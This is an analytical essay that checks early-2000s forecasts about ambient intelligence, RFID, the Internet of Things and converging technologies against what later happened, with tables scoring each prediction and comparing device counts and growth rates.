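In the 2001 design, hardware would be small enough to be hidden in walls, clothes and paint. Huge numbers of devices would form a temporary network for a single task. Software agents would negotiate for screens, data and bandwidth on their owners' behalf, and open platforms would let equipment from different makers take part.

The traveller, Maria, could then carry very little. Her wrist device needed a radio and a "key of keys", an identifier tied to her by a body measurement or a chip implant. When she gave her sales presentation, agents would assign her a projector and a keyboard, and a local server would briefly hold the decrypted slides.

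Like Maria's device, a modern phone sends its harder computing tasks to remote computers, but in most other respects it is the opposite of hers. It has its own fast processor, screen, camera and satellite receiver, and it works in rooms that contain no special equipment. A few companies own most of the data centres it relies on. Apple and Google, which opened their app stores in 2008, supply the operating systems on nearly all phones. An app seldom negotiates with the objects around it, because it can contact its maker's servers.

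Carmen's shared ride shows how much difference this makes.

| Step | Carmen's ride in the 2001 design | A ride-hailing app |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | She speaks to the system in her home | She enters a destination on her phone |
| Finding a driver | The system searches a trip database and checks that the driver is willing | The company's server offers the trip to drivers nearby |
| Checking the driver | A sensor in the car detects that the driver doesn't smoke | She sees ratings from earlier passengers |
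| Keeping in touch | Networks that both people wear connect to each other | Both phones report to the server |
| Starting the charge | The car's own network registers her as she gets in | The driver taps a button |
| Paying | A micropayment goes to the driver's electronic purse | The company charges her card and pays the driver |

Carmen's version needs equipment in her home, her clothes, a stranger's car and the city's transport system, and all of it must work together the first time it connects. The ride-hailing company needs two phones, which the passenger and driver have already bought. It writes the software for both, so it doesn't need to agree a standard with anyone. The car can be fifteen years old, and the company can enter a new city by recruiting drivers, without installing anything in the streets.

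Hotel rooms were harder to control by phone, because the heating and lights belong to the hotel. Ducatel and colleagues imagined that every object in a guest's room, from the door locks to the bath taps, would have its own internet address and take her instructions. A phone can only do this if the hotel has fitted equipment for it to control. Hilton announced rooms in 2017 where guests could adjust the heating, lights and television from its app, but a guest's phone can't control an ordinary room.

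### What held the rooms back

The cost of refitting buildings is one of the strongest explanations. Ducatel and colleagues recognised the problem, and wrote that how fast Maria's services spread would depend largely on how often owners replaced devices and buildings. They suggested leasing as a remedy, since people replace leased cars and appliances sooner. Network operators sold phones in a similar way, spreading the price over a contract, and many customers took a new phone every two or three years. In a decade one person might own four phones while a hotel refurbished a room once, so phones got better sensors and processors long before rooms did. This fits the verdicts on the scenarios, where claims about travel and delivery did much better than claims about devices and rooms.

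Somebody also had to pay for the shared equipment. The experts behind the scenarios could not find convincing revenue models for the fast networks that the stories assumed, or even for services running over them. Carmen's city needed beacons, sensors and new road signs, along with what Ducatel and colleagues called "considerable political nerve". The city had little reason to install sensors at junctions until many cars could receive their warnings, and drivers had little reason to buy receivers until many junctions had sensors. Mobile phones were useful from the start because their first owners could already call every other telephone.

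Shared infrastructure did appear where one body had the authority and income to build it, but few parts of the ambient intelligence vision had such a buyer. Electronic tolls in Singapore, introduced in 1998, were an exception. The government ran the roads, could require drivers to fit a device in their cars, and collected the tolls.

Missing standards are only part of the explanation. Standards did matter, and Punie (2003) pointed out in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life* that Europe's common GSM standard had contributed significantly to the success of mobile phones. But the ride-hailing company managed without an agreement between rival firms, and Ducatel and colleagues had noticed that American-led groups tended to succeed through proprietary dominance, which is a fair description of what Apple and Google later achieved.

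Standards matter more inside a building, where the lock, the lamps and the heating usually come from different makers. Apple, Google, Amazon and others backed Matter, a common standard for home devices first released in 2022. It made mixing brands easier, but it did not make ordinary homes resemble the scenarios. By 2003, two years after the scenarios came out, there was already good evidence that people preferred phones to smart homes. Punie wrote that year that smart homes had been around for more than a decade with little consumer interest, while mobile communications had been one of the great consumer successes of the 1990s.

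Power supply limited the hidden devices more than the rooms themselves. Ducatel and colleagues wanted objects that would generate their own electricity or use almost none. If a room instead has 50 wireless sensors with batteries that last two years, someone has to replace a battery about every two weeks. A phone owner has one battery to charge, and notices when it is flat. But lamps, heating controls and loudspeakers can use mains electricity, so a room could have been fairly intelligent without any advance in batteries, although the wiring would have added to the cost of the refit.

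Weak speech recognition, which the experts had foreseen, was a bigger obstacle, because people were supposed to control these rooms by talking, while phones could use a touchscreen instead. Yet when voice-controlled speakers reached millions of homes in the later 2010s, most people used them for music, timers and simple questions, and the rooms around them changed little. This suggests that speech recognition was not the only thing missing, although the test is imperfect because those speakers understood only a narrow range of requests.

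A deeper difficulty was knowing what people wanted when they hadn't asked for anything. Rogers (2006) made this her central criticism in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 and hoped for computers that would stay in the background. Rogers thought later research had fallen far short of this. Detailed studies of people ranging from patients with Alzheimer's disease to busy professionals had found their daily circumstances too subtle and individual for a machine to model. One example from IBM's BlueEyes project, which aimed to build computers that could sense people's physical and emotional states, was a television that turned itself on when someone made eye contact with it. Rogers pointed out that this would annoy a person who looked up from a book and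 stared into space.

Rogers expected systems that guide people by sensing their circumstances to succeed only in "highly constrained settings". That forecast has held up well. Braking a car for a cyclist is a narrow task with a clear measure of success, unlike adjusting a living room to its owner's mood. Rogers wanted designers to stop building machines that acted unprompted and to give people better tools for what they already wanted to do. The phone fits that advice in one respect, because its owner usually starts the interaction, but she hoped for more creative uses than many phones get.

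The wish for control explains less. It accounts for a few of the misses, but not for the general move from rooms to phones. The scenario experts repeatedly asked for an off switch, and in the annex Maria sometimes switches her device off and goes without it. Punie added that software agents become less predictable as they learn, which makes them harder to trust. He quoted a 1999 column by the engineer R. Lucky, who imagined a car that reported him for speeding and would not let him open the door if he parked illegally. Yet some drivers now let an app report their speed to an insurer in return for a lower premium, and people have accepted phones that record where they go. They seem to object most when a machine visibly overrules them, as a citywide limit on engines would.

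### What language models have changed

Language models have largely removed the speech and language obstacle and have also reduced the need for standards between programs. Maria's agent could bargain with the hotel's agent only if the two shared a technical language. When Google's agent phoned a dealership to book a car service, the dealership needed only a telephone and someone to answer it. Agents can also use websites designed for people. This is slower and more error-prone than exchanging data directly, but it lets an agent deal with businesses that have installed nothing new.

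The other obstacles have hardly changed. A language model cannot warm a hotel room if the radiator has a manual valve, and the hotel still has to decide whether an electronic one is worth the money. Hidden sensors still need power. Rogers's objection also still applies to any system meant to act without being asked, because interpreting a sentence is different from inferring what a silent person wants. Such a system can at least use a language model to generate a sensible question before it acts. Control may matter more now, because an agent that can spend its owner's money can do more harm than one that dims the lights.

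### What ISTAG got right about money

Ducatel and colleagues admitted that the business case was "not yet self-evident", but their suggestions about it have held up better than most of their hardware forecasts. They listed free services paid for by advertising, and information that very large communities of users would provide as a gift or at almost no cost. In the annex on Dimitrios, they described free devices for young people, supported by personal profiles, personalised advertising and matching people with one another. Service providers would profit from the information that users shared. They described this model three years before Facebook opened, and it is close to how social networks came to work.

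The idea was not especially daring in February 2001. Commercial television and web portals already relied on advertising, Google had begun selling search advertisements the previous autumn, and Wikipedia had opened in January. Burgelman later remarked that hardly anyone had foreseen user-made content, although his own report had mentioned it in its suggestion about user communities. He was right in the sense that the idea took up only a line or two and had little effect on the stories, where people mostly receive services from companies and public bodies.

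Ducatel and colleagues also understood why a company might give its service away at first. They cited Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, because *n* users can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 possible connections, and a hundred make 4,950. Most of those pairs will never want to talk, so the law exaggerates the gain, but growing faster than its rivals does in itself make a service more attractive.

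"Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010" was less successful at predicting who would benefit. It expected "multi-service vendors", similar to credit-card companies or loyalty schemes, to lease software agents to its fictional traveller, Maria, and sell her packages of travel services. Customers might visit franchised shops to load their preferences. Hotel chains, travel agencies and car-hire firms would form large alliances, and an existing mobile-phone maker might supply the device, since Europe led that industry. Instead, Apple and Google took the central position, and Nokia, Europe's largest phone maker, sold its handset business to Microsoft in 2014. The annex also warned that Maria would find it hard to leave her vendor because the agents that knew her habits would stay behind, a problem that remained under Apple and Google.

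### How the field changed its mind

José and colleagues complained in 2010 that researchers kept building technology for the old scenarios from scratch, a practical consequence of having no common platform. Phone app developers can rely on the positioning, payments and microphone already on the customer's phone, whereas a team with an idea for an intelligent room often had to build the room first. Some researchers later moved much of the intelligence out of the room. *IAServ*, for example, describes a cloud-based home-care platform for older people and discusses controlling household appliances through mobile devices.

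In *The AMI innovation narrative*, Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon trace ambient intelligence to a presentation at Philips in June 1998 and conclude that its original promise of intelligence "has largely failed". In their account, the vision survived partly because nobody had defined what would count as intelligence, so its promoters could revise and postpone the promise when results disappointed. This mattered for public spending because the European programme that took up the vision had a budget of €3.7 billion over four years for electronics, materials science and engineering.

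Some critics considered a completely seamless infrastructure a myth. Real networks have gaps, incompatible parts and separate bills, and people get by with them. In the mid-2000s, someone in Singapore could already call a taxi by texting a code for their location. The system was clumsy compared with the one in Carmen's story, but it worked with ordinary phones, and ride-hailing companies later improved on the same basic idea.

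*Ambient Intelligence 2.0* argues instead that the first scenarios failed because people no longer wanted them. The early vision was to make individuals as productive as possible at an unprecedented pace, even at the risk of alienation. After ten years of research, the paper argues, people turned out to prefer a more balanced life in which technology served them instead of driving them. It proposes replacing the early vision with "synergetic prosperity", which would balance mind with body and community with the earth.

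This explanation is hard to accept. Billions of people bought phones that let them work at any hour and interrupted them all day, which is much the same life that Maria led. They may have disliked parts of that hurried, connected life, but that can't be what kept intelligent rooms off the market. Ducatel and colleagues had also noticed the problem in 2001, when they wrote that Maria seemed to live and work in "a pressure cooker". The new aim is also much harder to score, because people could argue indefinitely about whether technology has balanced community with the earth, whereas anyone can check whether a hotel room sets its own temperature.

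### Did the warnings do better than the promises?

Europe also funded research into the risks of ambient intelligence. The project Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence (SWAMI) began in February 2005 with five partners, including the Seville institute that had developed the original scenarios. The team identified threats to privacy, identity, security and trust, and a risk of new digital divides, according to *The potential dangers of Ambient Intelligence*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The team argued that ambient intelligence could not work without constantly recording where people were and what they did.

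The team reviewed existing projects, held workshops and wrote four stories, which they checked for technical plausibility and against press reports of similar events. In the first story in *Dark scenarios* (2010), Paul Sebastiani loses contact with his home security system and receives a message telling him to click a link to get it back. His son fools an iris scanner with a printed picture of Paul's eye. An unwanted advertisement appears on the screen while Paul's wife, Maruja, is giving a presentation. The automatic minutes, made from the sound alone, leave her boss thinking she was badly prepared. A gang reads a radio tag in a blouse she has borrowed, finds the blouse's owner through the shop's customer database, and burgles the owner's flat.

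Several of these warnings came true. Criminals now routinely lock computer systems and demand payment, although they target hospitals and companies more often than smart homes. In 2017 German hackers unlocked a Samsung phone with a photograph of its owner's eye and a contact lens. Advertisers track people's movements and build profiles from data that few people knowingly gave. Software writes the minutes of many meetings. But it has not become common for burglars to choose victims by scanning their clothes.

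Another story concerns the Data Mining Corporation, which wants a worldwide monopoly in personal data. Three employees steal records on about 16 million people, and the company hides the theft. No data broker has gained such a monopoly, but the theft and the cover-up were realistic. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, and Uber hid the breach for about a year.

On this evidence the warnings held up better than the promises, but they were judged by an easier standard. A crime can be a serious problem even if it affects one person in a thousand, while a convenience has to work for most people before it counts as ordinary. The check against press reports also favoured dangers that already existed. In CORDIS's *Personal data protection vital to future civil liberties*, David Wright, who coordinated information for the project, said most people would be shocked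 by how much of their supposedly private information was already public.

Warnings about ambient intelligence held up better than its promises partly because the promised comforts depended on particular equipment in particular rooms, while the dangers depended only on someone collecting the data, which phones and websites did just as well. *Ambient intelligence governance review* also suggests that researchers were slow to build in protection. It found that only three of 18 projects proposing mobile components had included a security mechanism in their designs.

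The SWAMI team were no better than the optimists at forecasting the hardware. Their book, *Safeguards in a world of ambient intelligence* (2008), warned that "every manufactured product", including clothes, money, carpets and the paint on walls, would soon contain networks of tiny sensors. In December 2026, most clothes, carpets and wall paint contain no electronics.

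## Did the Internet of Things arrive as forecast?

The Internet of Things now exists on a large scale. Salivio (2026), in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy*, reported a count of about 21.1 billion connected objects, excluding phones and computers, at the end of 2025. Forecasters in the 2000s expected it to grow out of radio tags on ordinary goods, but most of the objects in that count are things that needed electricity anyway, such as televisions, loudspeakers, cameras and meters. The total is also much smaller than in the most famous forecast of the period, which was 50 billion connected devices by 2020.

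### What the ITU expected in 2005

Over 1.8 billion mobile phones were in use at the end of 2004, and ITU analysts saw them as an early sign of a network that would soon reach much further, perhaps to "a fridge, a car, a cup of tea". They expected tags to give objects an identity that a computer could check from a distance, and sensors to let objects detect changes in their surroundings. Razors, shoes and packaging would contain computing power, so computing on dedicated devices would slowly disappear. Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the molecular level, would speed up the process.

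The ITU's promise that "everything" from "tires to toothbrushes" would be connected came true for tyres and toothbrushes within the report's loose ten-year horizon, but not for everything in that range. The United States has required new cars to warn of low tyre pressure since 2007, and many carmakers do this with a small radio sensor in each wheel. Oral-B brought out a Bluetooth toothbrush in 2014. Most household objects without a motor, a lamp or a screen still have no connection.

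The forecast about dedicated devices was wrong about direction as well as timing. Baburajan (2026), in *Ericsson Mobility Report*, reports 7.74 billion smartphone subscriptions in 2026, more than four times the number of mobile phones of any kind in 2004. Makers of connected goods use ordinary silicon chips, which became smaller and cheaper in the usual way, without the push from nanotechnology that the ITU described.

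The ITU's best forecast, as recounted in RFID Journal's *UN Publishes “Internet of Things” Report* (2005), was that developing countries would shape the technology instead of passively following, with China and India most likely to lead. Chinese operators had 27% of the world's Internet of Things connections on mobile networks in 2015 and about 75% in 2020, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). India is far behind but growing quickly. Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026) gives 69 million connections for the Indian operator Airtel, more than double the year before, against 1.48 billion for China Mobile.

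### How far RFID has spread

A basic RFID tag has a chip and an antenna but no battery. It draws power from a reader's radio waves and sends back a number, which a computer looks up. Unlike a barcode, the tag doesn't have to be visible, so a shop assistant can count a rail of jeans in a few seconds by passing a reader along it.

In September 2008 the European Commission and EPoSS reported that RFID was widely expected to be "mainstream in the retail industry around 2010". They thought replacing the barcode would be the first large-scale use of the Internet of Things. This was bold for a two-year forecast, because Walmart had told its hundred largest suppliers to tag their pallets and cases by January 2005, and the scheme had publicly fallen well short. In 2010 Walmart was starting again on a smaller scale, with jeans and other basic clothing, so the forecast had not come true by its date.

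The forecast came true later for clothes. Inditex, which owns Zara, and Uniqlo now tag nearly every garment they sell, and Walmart requires tags on clothing and many household goods. The RAIN Alliance, a trade body for the type of tag that shops and warehouses mostly use, counted about 53 billion chips shipped in 2024. Adoption in logistics is uneven. UPS puts RFID labels on parcels in the United States, partly so that sensors can detect a parcel being loaded onto the wrong van, but printed codes are still the main way of tracking goods around the world.

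RFID has hardly reached groceries. Only in October 2025 did Walmart announce plans to put RFID tags on fresh meat, baked goods and deli food, to help staff track sell-by dates. GS1, the organisation that manages barcodes, says that shops and others scan them more than 10 billion times a day, so the number of RFID chips supplied in a year equals about five days of barcode scans. GS1's next big project is to get shop tills everywhere to read printed two-dimensional codes, which hold more information than striped barcodes, by the end of 2027.

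The European Commission and EPoSS correctly identified the main obstacles as the price of tags, trouble with metals and liquids, and worries about privacy. They wrote that the price had to fall below one cent, but a basic tag still costs several US cents. A four-cent tag adds 0.2% to the cost of a $20 shirt and 4% to that of a $1 yoghurt, which is more than many supermarkets earn on the yoghurt. Supermarkets are also full of cans and bottles, and metal reflects radio waves while water absorbs them. Tags suit clothes better, because clothes are dry and come in so many sizes and colours that shops often lose track of their stock. The mistake was to assume that the electronics industry would soon remove these obstacles, when it has only reduced them. Carmen's tagged groceries in the ISTAG scenarios depended on the same assumption.

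Privacy mattered less than either group of forecasters expected. The ITU thought persuading people to adopt RFID might be one of the most important challenges, and the roadmap described an American campaign against tags in supermarkets. But shops mainly used the tags to count stock, so customers did not have to adopt anything, and many people who buy a tagged shirt probably never notice the tag.

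The ITU had reported a US Food and Drug Administration target of radio tags on most drug bottles by 2007, but the target was not met. Regulators in the United States and the European Union later required a unique number on each pack of most prescription medicines, which manufacturers print as a two-dimensional code. Pharmacists can scan the code to check whether the number is genuine, which gives patients much the same protection against counterfeits as a radio tag would.

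### The roadmap's other dates

The European Commission and EPoSS gave dates for their forecasts in two sets of tables, one extrapolating from existing research and the other covering subjects that needed new or more intensive work. Many entries, such as "interacting objects" and "integrated industries", are too vague to test. The table below contains the more specific ones, along with a few claims from the text.

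| Expectation | Date given | Verdict at that date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFID is mainstream in retail | Around 2010 | Not happened | Late, in clothing |
| Drug makers adopt RFID | Before 2010 | Not happened | In another form |
| Two billion phones have near-field communication, which can read tags | 2012 | Not happened | Late |
| People have smart appliances | 2010–2015 | On time | On time |
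| People carry biometric identification | 2010–2015 | On time | On time |
| The Internet of Things has a first form of global governance | 2010–2015 | Not happened | Not happened |
| Connected devices harvest their own energy | 2010–2015 | Not happened | Not happened |
| Sensors inside the body monitor health | 2015–2020 | On time | On time |
| Tags carry code and direct the goods they are attached to | 2015–2020 | In another form | In another form |
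| A single numbering scheme covers every object | None | Cannot be scored | Not happened |

Three of the nine dated claims came true on time, a hit rate of 33%, compared with 19% for the ISTAG scenarios. Seven of all ten claims have now come true in some form. But ten claims are very few, and another scorer might pick different entries. One of the three hits, on biometric passports, was also easy to predict because many countries were already issuing them in 2008.

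The numbering scheme was supposed to work like IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, and make every object in the world identifiable. IPv6 has enough addresses for this (2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸), but getting people to agree on one scheme was difficult. Two incompatible schemes for tags were already competing, one from the industry body EPCglobal and one from the Ubiquitous Networking Lab in Tokyo. The roadmap also warned that whoever controlled EPCglobal's central directory, which the American company Verisign hosted, could isolate a company or its products.

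EPCglobal's numbers became the usual choice for tags in shops, but few companies came to depend on the central directory. Other objects use different kinds of address. A Wi-Fi camera has an internet address, while a Bluetooth toothbrush usually has only a short-range address that the owner's phone recognises. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) puts Wi-Fi at 32% of connections, Bluetooth at 24% and mobile networks at 22%.

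The European Commission and EPoSS had predicted this fragmentation if nobody imposed a common approach. But they were wrong that wide adoption required interoperability. A doorbell maker can connect its product to its own servers and app, and the doorbell will sell even if it can't communicate with the heating. Ride-hailing companies avoided the need for common standards in the same way.

The energy forecast is harder to score because the roadmap's two sets of tables give different dates. One has devices harvesting energy from light and other sources in 2010 to 2015, while the other leaves "elements of energy harvesting" until after 2020. The verdict above uses the earlier date because only that one allows a test. The main text was much firmer than either set of tables, stating that all such devices would obviously need to harvest their own energy. A few do, including some wireless light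 switches powered by the push of a finger and ordinary RFID tags, which run on the reader's radio waves, as they did in 2008. But engineers found it easier to make batteries last. Newer Wi-Fi chips sleep until an agreed time, then wake briefly to send their data, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* describes the cheap, simple devices on mobile networks as having long battery lives.

The roadmap's most ambitious idea was a tag that carries its own program. The program would read the parcel's position, choose its route, and perhaps ask the sender whether to redirect it to a buyer who had offered more. Delivery companies can now reroute parcels in transit, and customers can often redirect them from a phone. But the program that does this runs on the delivery company's computers, and the label holds little more than a number and an address. Intelligence moved out of the parcel, much as it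 moved out of the hotel room, because it is far cheaper to update one program on a server than to replace the code in millions of tags.

Medical sensors did better. From 2014, people with diabetes in Europe could buy a glucose sensor with a thin filament that sits under the skin, and later versions send readings straight to a phone. For the far future, the European Commission and EPoSS imagined pills containing "smart dust" that would block the drug's release if it detected an overdose. In 2017 the US regulator approved a much simpler pill, with a sensor that records when the patient has swallowed it. The company behind the sensor went bankrupt in 2020.

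The roadmap underestimated how much data there would be. It cited business forecasts that the world would store more than 220 exabytes (220 billion gigabytes) in 2015, partly because of the growing number of connected objects. In the third quarter of 2026, mobile networks carried 229 exabytes every month, according to Baburajan, though traffic and storage are different measures. Baburajan attributes about 77% of mobile data traffic to video, so people watching video probably account for far more of the growth than objects reporting their condition.

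### Fifty billion devices by 2020

Neither the ITU's public summary nor the roadmap predicted how many devices there would be, but people in industry did. In March 2010 Hans Vestberg, the new chief executive of Ericsson, which makes mobile-network equipment, told Fortune, "Our vision is that by 2020 we will have 50 billion connected devices." According to *Ericsson CEO* (Mehta, 2010), he had in mind machines such as pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters. Dave Evans of Cisco, which makes internet equipment, published the same figure in a 2011 white paper.

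Vestberg had a reason for optimism. People in the industry had once expected mobile phones to stop at a billion subscribers, but there were more than 4.6 billion subscriptions by the end of 2009. In the same interview, Vestberg said that the industry tends to overestimate the next two or three years and underestimate the next ten. But the ten-year forecast of 50 billion was more than twice the actual number.

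Both companies soon lowered their forecasts. By 2016 Evans expected 30 billion devices in 2020 and Ericsson expected 28 billion in 2021, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). IBM's 2012 forecast of a trillion devices by 2015 was even further off. In 2016 Cisco forecast 26.3 billion devices and connections for 2020, including phones, computers and televisions, up from 16.3 billion in 2015. IoT Analytics counted 21.7 billion at the end of 2020, so Cisco's 2016 forecast was about 21% too high and its original one about 130% too high.

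Yearly growth rates show how optimistic each forecast was. The rate is (end ÷ start)^(1/years) − 1, so Cisco's 2016 forecast implied (26.3 ÷ 16.3)^(1/5) − 1, or about 10% a year. Vestberg gave no starting number for connected devices, so the table uses the 4.6 billion mobile subscriptions he mentioned. Evans started from an estimate of 12.5 billion devices in 2010.

| Forecast or outcome | Start | End | Growth per year |
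|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's forecast, 2010 | 4.6 billion, end of 2009 | 50 billion, end of 2020 | 24% |
| Cisco's forecast, 2011 | 12.5 billion, 2010 | 50 billion, 2020 | 15% |
| Outcome from the same start | 12.5 billion, 2010 | 21.7 billion, 2020 | 6% |
| Cisco's forecast, 2016 | 16.3 billion, 2015 | 26.3 billion, 2020 | 10% |
| Outcome from the same start | 16.3 billion, 2015 | 21.7 billion, 2020 | 6% |

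The outcomes are approximate because Cisco and IoT Analytics count slightly differently. Ericsson's own count of nearly 23 billion at the start of 2020 would raise the last figure to about 7%. Even so, growth was well below all three forecasts. Over a decade, a difference of nine percentage points a year separates a fourfold increase from one of about 1.7 times.

IoT Analytics forecast the number of connected devices in 2025 far more accurately in 2018 than in 2020. Its 2018 forecast of 21.5 billion, which left out phones and computers, was only about 2% above the outcome of 21.1 billion. In 2020 the firm raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, which was 46% too high. It had seen a boom in China, in wearable and home devices, and in long-range networks for low-power devices, and it expected the boom to continue. The revised forecast required growth of 21% a year from 2020 to 2025, but actual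 growth averaged about 12.5%. IoT Business News, carrying the firm's 2025 update, mentions how close the 2018 forecast came but does not mention the 2020 one.

### How the definition changes the total

In January 2020 Eseye, a company that sells connections for such devices, announced that the true figure was about nine billion, 41 billion short of the forecast. Rogerson (2020), in *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?*, asked Ericsson about this. Stephen Carson, a marketing manager there, replied that nine billion covered only subscriptions, of which there were 8.7 billion. He added 1.7 billion machines on mobile networks and 12.5 billion devices on other networks, for a total of 22.9 billion, about two and a half times Eseye's figure.

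The counts for the end of 2025 vary even more:

| What the count includes | Devices |
|---|---|
| Objects on mobile networks only | 2.4 to 4.5 billion |
| All connected objects, without phones and computers | 21 to 22.3 billion |
| The same, with smartphones | About 30 billion |

Researchers agree closely on the middle row. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives 21 billion, almost 60% of them consumer devices, and Ericsson gives 22.3 billion. The third row adds the 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions of 2025 to Ericsson's figure. Computers and tablets would add a couple of billion more. The rows are easy to confuse because writers often use the same words for them. For example, Saunders's *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (2026) puts "the total number of IoT connections"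 at a little over 4 billion, which matches the mobile-network counts and is about a fifth of the middle-row figures.

Sources disagree even on the first row, and nearly all of the difference concerns China. Advanced Television reports 4.2 billion connections on mobile networks, of which the three big Chinese operators claim 2.95 billion. Transforma Insights counts only 2.4 billion, with 54%, or 1.3 billion, in China. Outside China the two counts are close, at about 1.25 billion and 1.1 billion. Any estimate of the world total therefore depends largely on how far one relies on the Chinese operators' figures.

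The estimates are uncertain partly because nobody can count the devices directly. Analysts add up annual sales, subtract an allowance for discarded products, and guess how many buyers ever switch the connection on. An analyst at IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that the connection is switched on in about 90% of phones and similar devices, but in perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

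The forecast was wrong under all of these definitions, since the largest total for 2020 was under half of 50 billion. If current forecasts are right, the total including smartphones should reach 50 billion between about 2030 and 2033. Excluding smartphones, IoT Business News expects 50 billion by 2035, while Transforma Insights expects only 48 billion by then. Counting RFID tags would change the answer, because companies now ship more than 50 billion of them a year. The usual counts exclude them because a tag transmits only when an RFID reader signals it. Their exclusion is odd, given that the ITU and the European Commission expected tags to be the foundation of the Internet of Things.

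### Did commercial interest push the number up?

Ericsson hoped to sell the networks that would carry this traffic, and Cisco hoped to sell the equipment for them. Employees of RFID chip makers also contributed to the 2008 roadmap. One of its two authors worked for Hitachi, and the invited experts included people from NXP and Infineon. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts about the Internet of Things in 2013, told IEEE Spectrum that enthusiastic predictions came more often from people who were marketing it or whose income depended on it.

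Ericsson offered a different explanation. Carson told Rogerson that the 50 billion had been a vision, not a prediction, and that Ericsson made no real predictions until 2015. ISTAG used the same defence, but it is weaker here because Vestberg had given a date and a number. Carson also said that the vision assumed about ten devices for just about everyone, and that this had come true in many rich countries but not in Africa and other poorer places. But fifty billion devices at ten each is enough for only five billion people. The world had 7.8 billion in 2020, so the vision already left out 2.8 billion, about twice the population of Africa. If many rich countries really had reached ten devices a head, the error was to expect most of the poorer world to catch up within a decade.

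Commercial interest does not fully explain why Ericsson's forecast was too high, because its other forecasts, including those for products it sells, were not consistently too high. IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026) sets out Ericsson's comparison of its 2019 forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Mobile data traffic was 9% lower than forecast, but Ericsson had underestimated 5G subscriptions by 14% and wireless home broadband connections by 16%. Its forecast for smartphone subscriptions was within 1%. Ericsson chose which forecasts to compare, so the comparison may make it look more accurate than it was, but a company that always exaggerated its own market would not have underestimated 5G subscriptions.

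Ericsson knew more when it made its 2019 forecasts than it had in 2010. By 2019 it had years of measurements, and phones and mobile subscriptions were familiar products. In 2010 the market for connected machines had barely started, and its forecast of 50 billion depended on devices that nobody had yet designed. Ericsson gave a similar reason for its misses on traffic, saying that new devices and services such as augmented reality had not arrived or grown as expected. When there is so little evidence, commercial interest may well decide whether a guess is high or low. It also helps to explain why the 2010 forecast became famous, since every company with something to connect had a use for a large number. IEEE Spectrum found people still quoting 50 billion in 2016, after both Ericsson and Evans had given it up.

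## What became of the promises of converging technologies?

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the 2002 American report, said that its visions could come true within 20 years, by 2022. Armies now have the drones it described, and phones can do much of what its imagined universal translator would do. But people still don't drive cars by thought, and surgeons can't order replacement kidneys grown in a laboratory. In a survey, the report's contributors gave more cautious dates than the report itself, and theirs were closer to the truth.

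### The case for convergence

The report's editors, Roco and Bainbridge, both worked for the National Science Foundation. They based their case on the size of the structures nanotechnology deals with, which are no more than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Their follow-up volume, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2005), pointed out how much of nature and industry shares this scale. A DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide, and some transistors had already shrunk to 50 nanometres. The gaps between nerve cells are also nanoscale, as are the sacs that store the chemicals crossing them.

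If cells, chips and nerves are all made of parts this small, an instrument that can see and move those parts will help biologists, chip designers and neuroscientists. Researchers can borrow methods from other fields until the boundaries between fields no longer matter. Engineers who can use all four fields could then build devices that work directly with the body and brain, and so improve people's senses, memory, health and ability to work together.

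The argument combines a forecast about science with many forecasts about products, and either kind could come true without the other. Biology and computing might merge without giving anyone a better memory, and ordinary medical engineering might produce a brain implant even if the two fields stayed separate.

Bainbridge and Roco expected "a major phase change" in science, which they distinguished from the everyday growth of interdisciplinary fields such as biochemistry. Nanoscience did grow. Roco (2023) reports in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* that about 6% of the world's scientific papers in 2020 had a nanoscale element. The number of such papers had risen by about 13% a year since 2000, compared with 3.3% for technology papers in general.

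But growth in one subject is different from a merger of several, and some of the growth may be relabelling. Nordmann (2004), in *Converging Technologies*, the report of a European Commission expert group, observed that grants gave scientists a strong incentive to describe themselves as nanoscale researchers. Bainbridge looked at 96 projects funded by the National Science Foundation and found that they tended to connect "one small corner of one field" with a neighbouring corner of another. That is still a fair description of most such work. The phase change has not happened, and in 2026 biology, computing and psychology remain separate subjects with their own departments and journals, although people in them collaborate more than they used to.

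### Ten promises after 20 years

The executive summary of the 2002 report set out research priorities, and a passage called "Future Prospects" added 20 visions. The table shows scores for ten of the more definite claims among these priorities and visions.

| Promise | End of 2022 | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines transform factory work and driving | Not happened | Not happened | Only patients in trials have such links. |
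| People communicate directly from brain to brain | Not happened | Not happened | Experimenters have sent very simple signals. |
| "The Communicator" removes barriers of language, distance, disability and knowledge | In another form | In another form | Phones and video-calling software translate, add captions and explain. |
| Nanoscale machines treat patients | Not happened | Not happened | Nanoparticles carry drugs, but they are not machines. |
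| Engineered implants and tissues replace organs | Not happened | Not happened | More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant. |
| A Human Cognome Project explains the structure and workings of the mind | Not happened | Not happened | Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. |
| Uninhabited combat vehicles take over dangerous missions | On time | On time | Both sides in Ukraine rely on drones. |
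| A predictive science of society gives warning of upheavals | Not happened | Not happened | Even individual lives have proved hard to predict. |
| Builders make everything from homes to aircraft out of materials that adapt to conditions | Not happened | Not happened | Airliners contain much more carbon fibre, but it does not adapt. |
| Robots build bases in space, and companies profit from its resources | Not happened | Not happened | Rockets are reusable, but nobody has built a base or opened a mine. |

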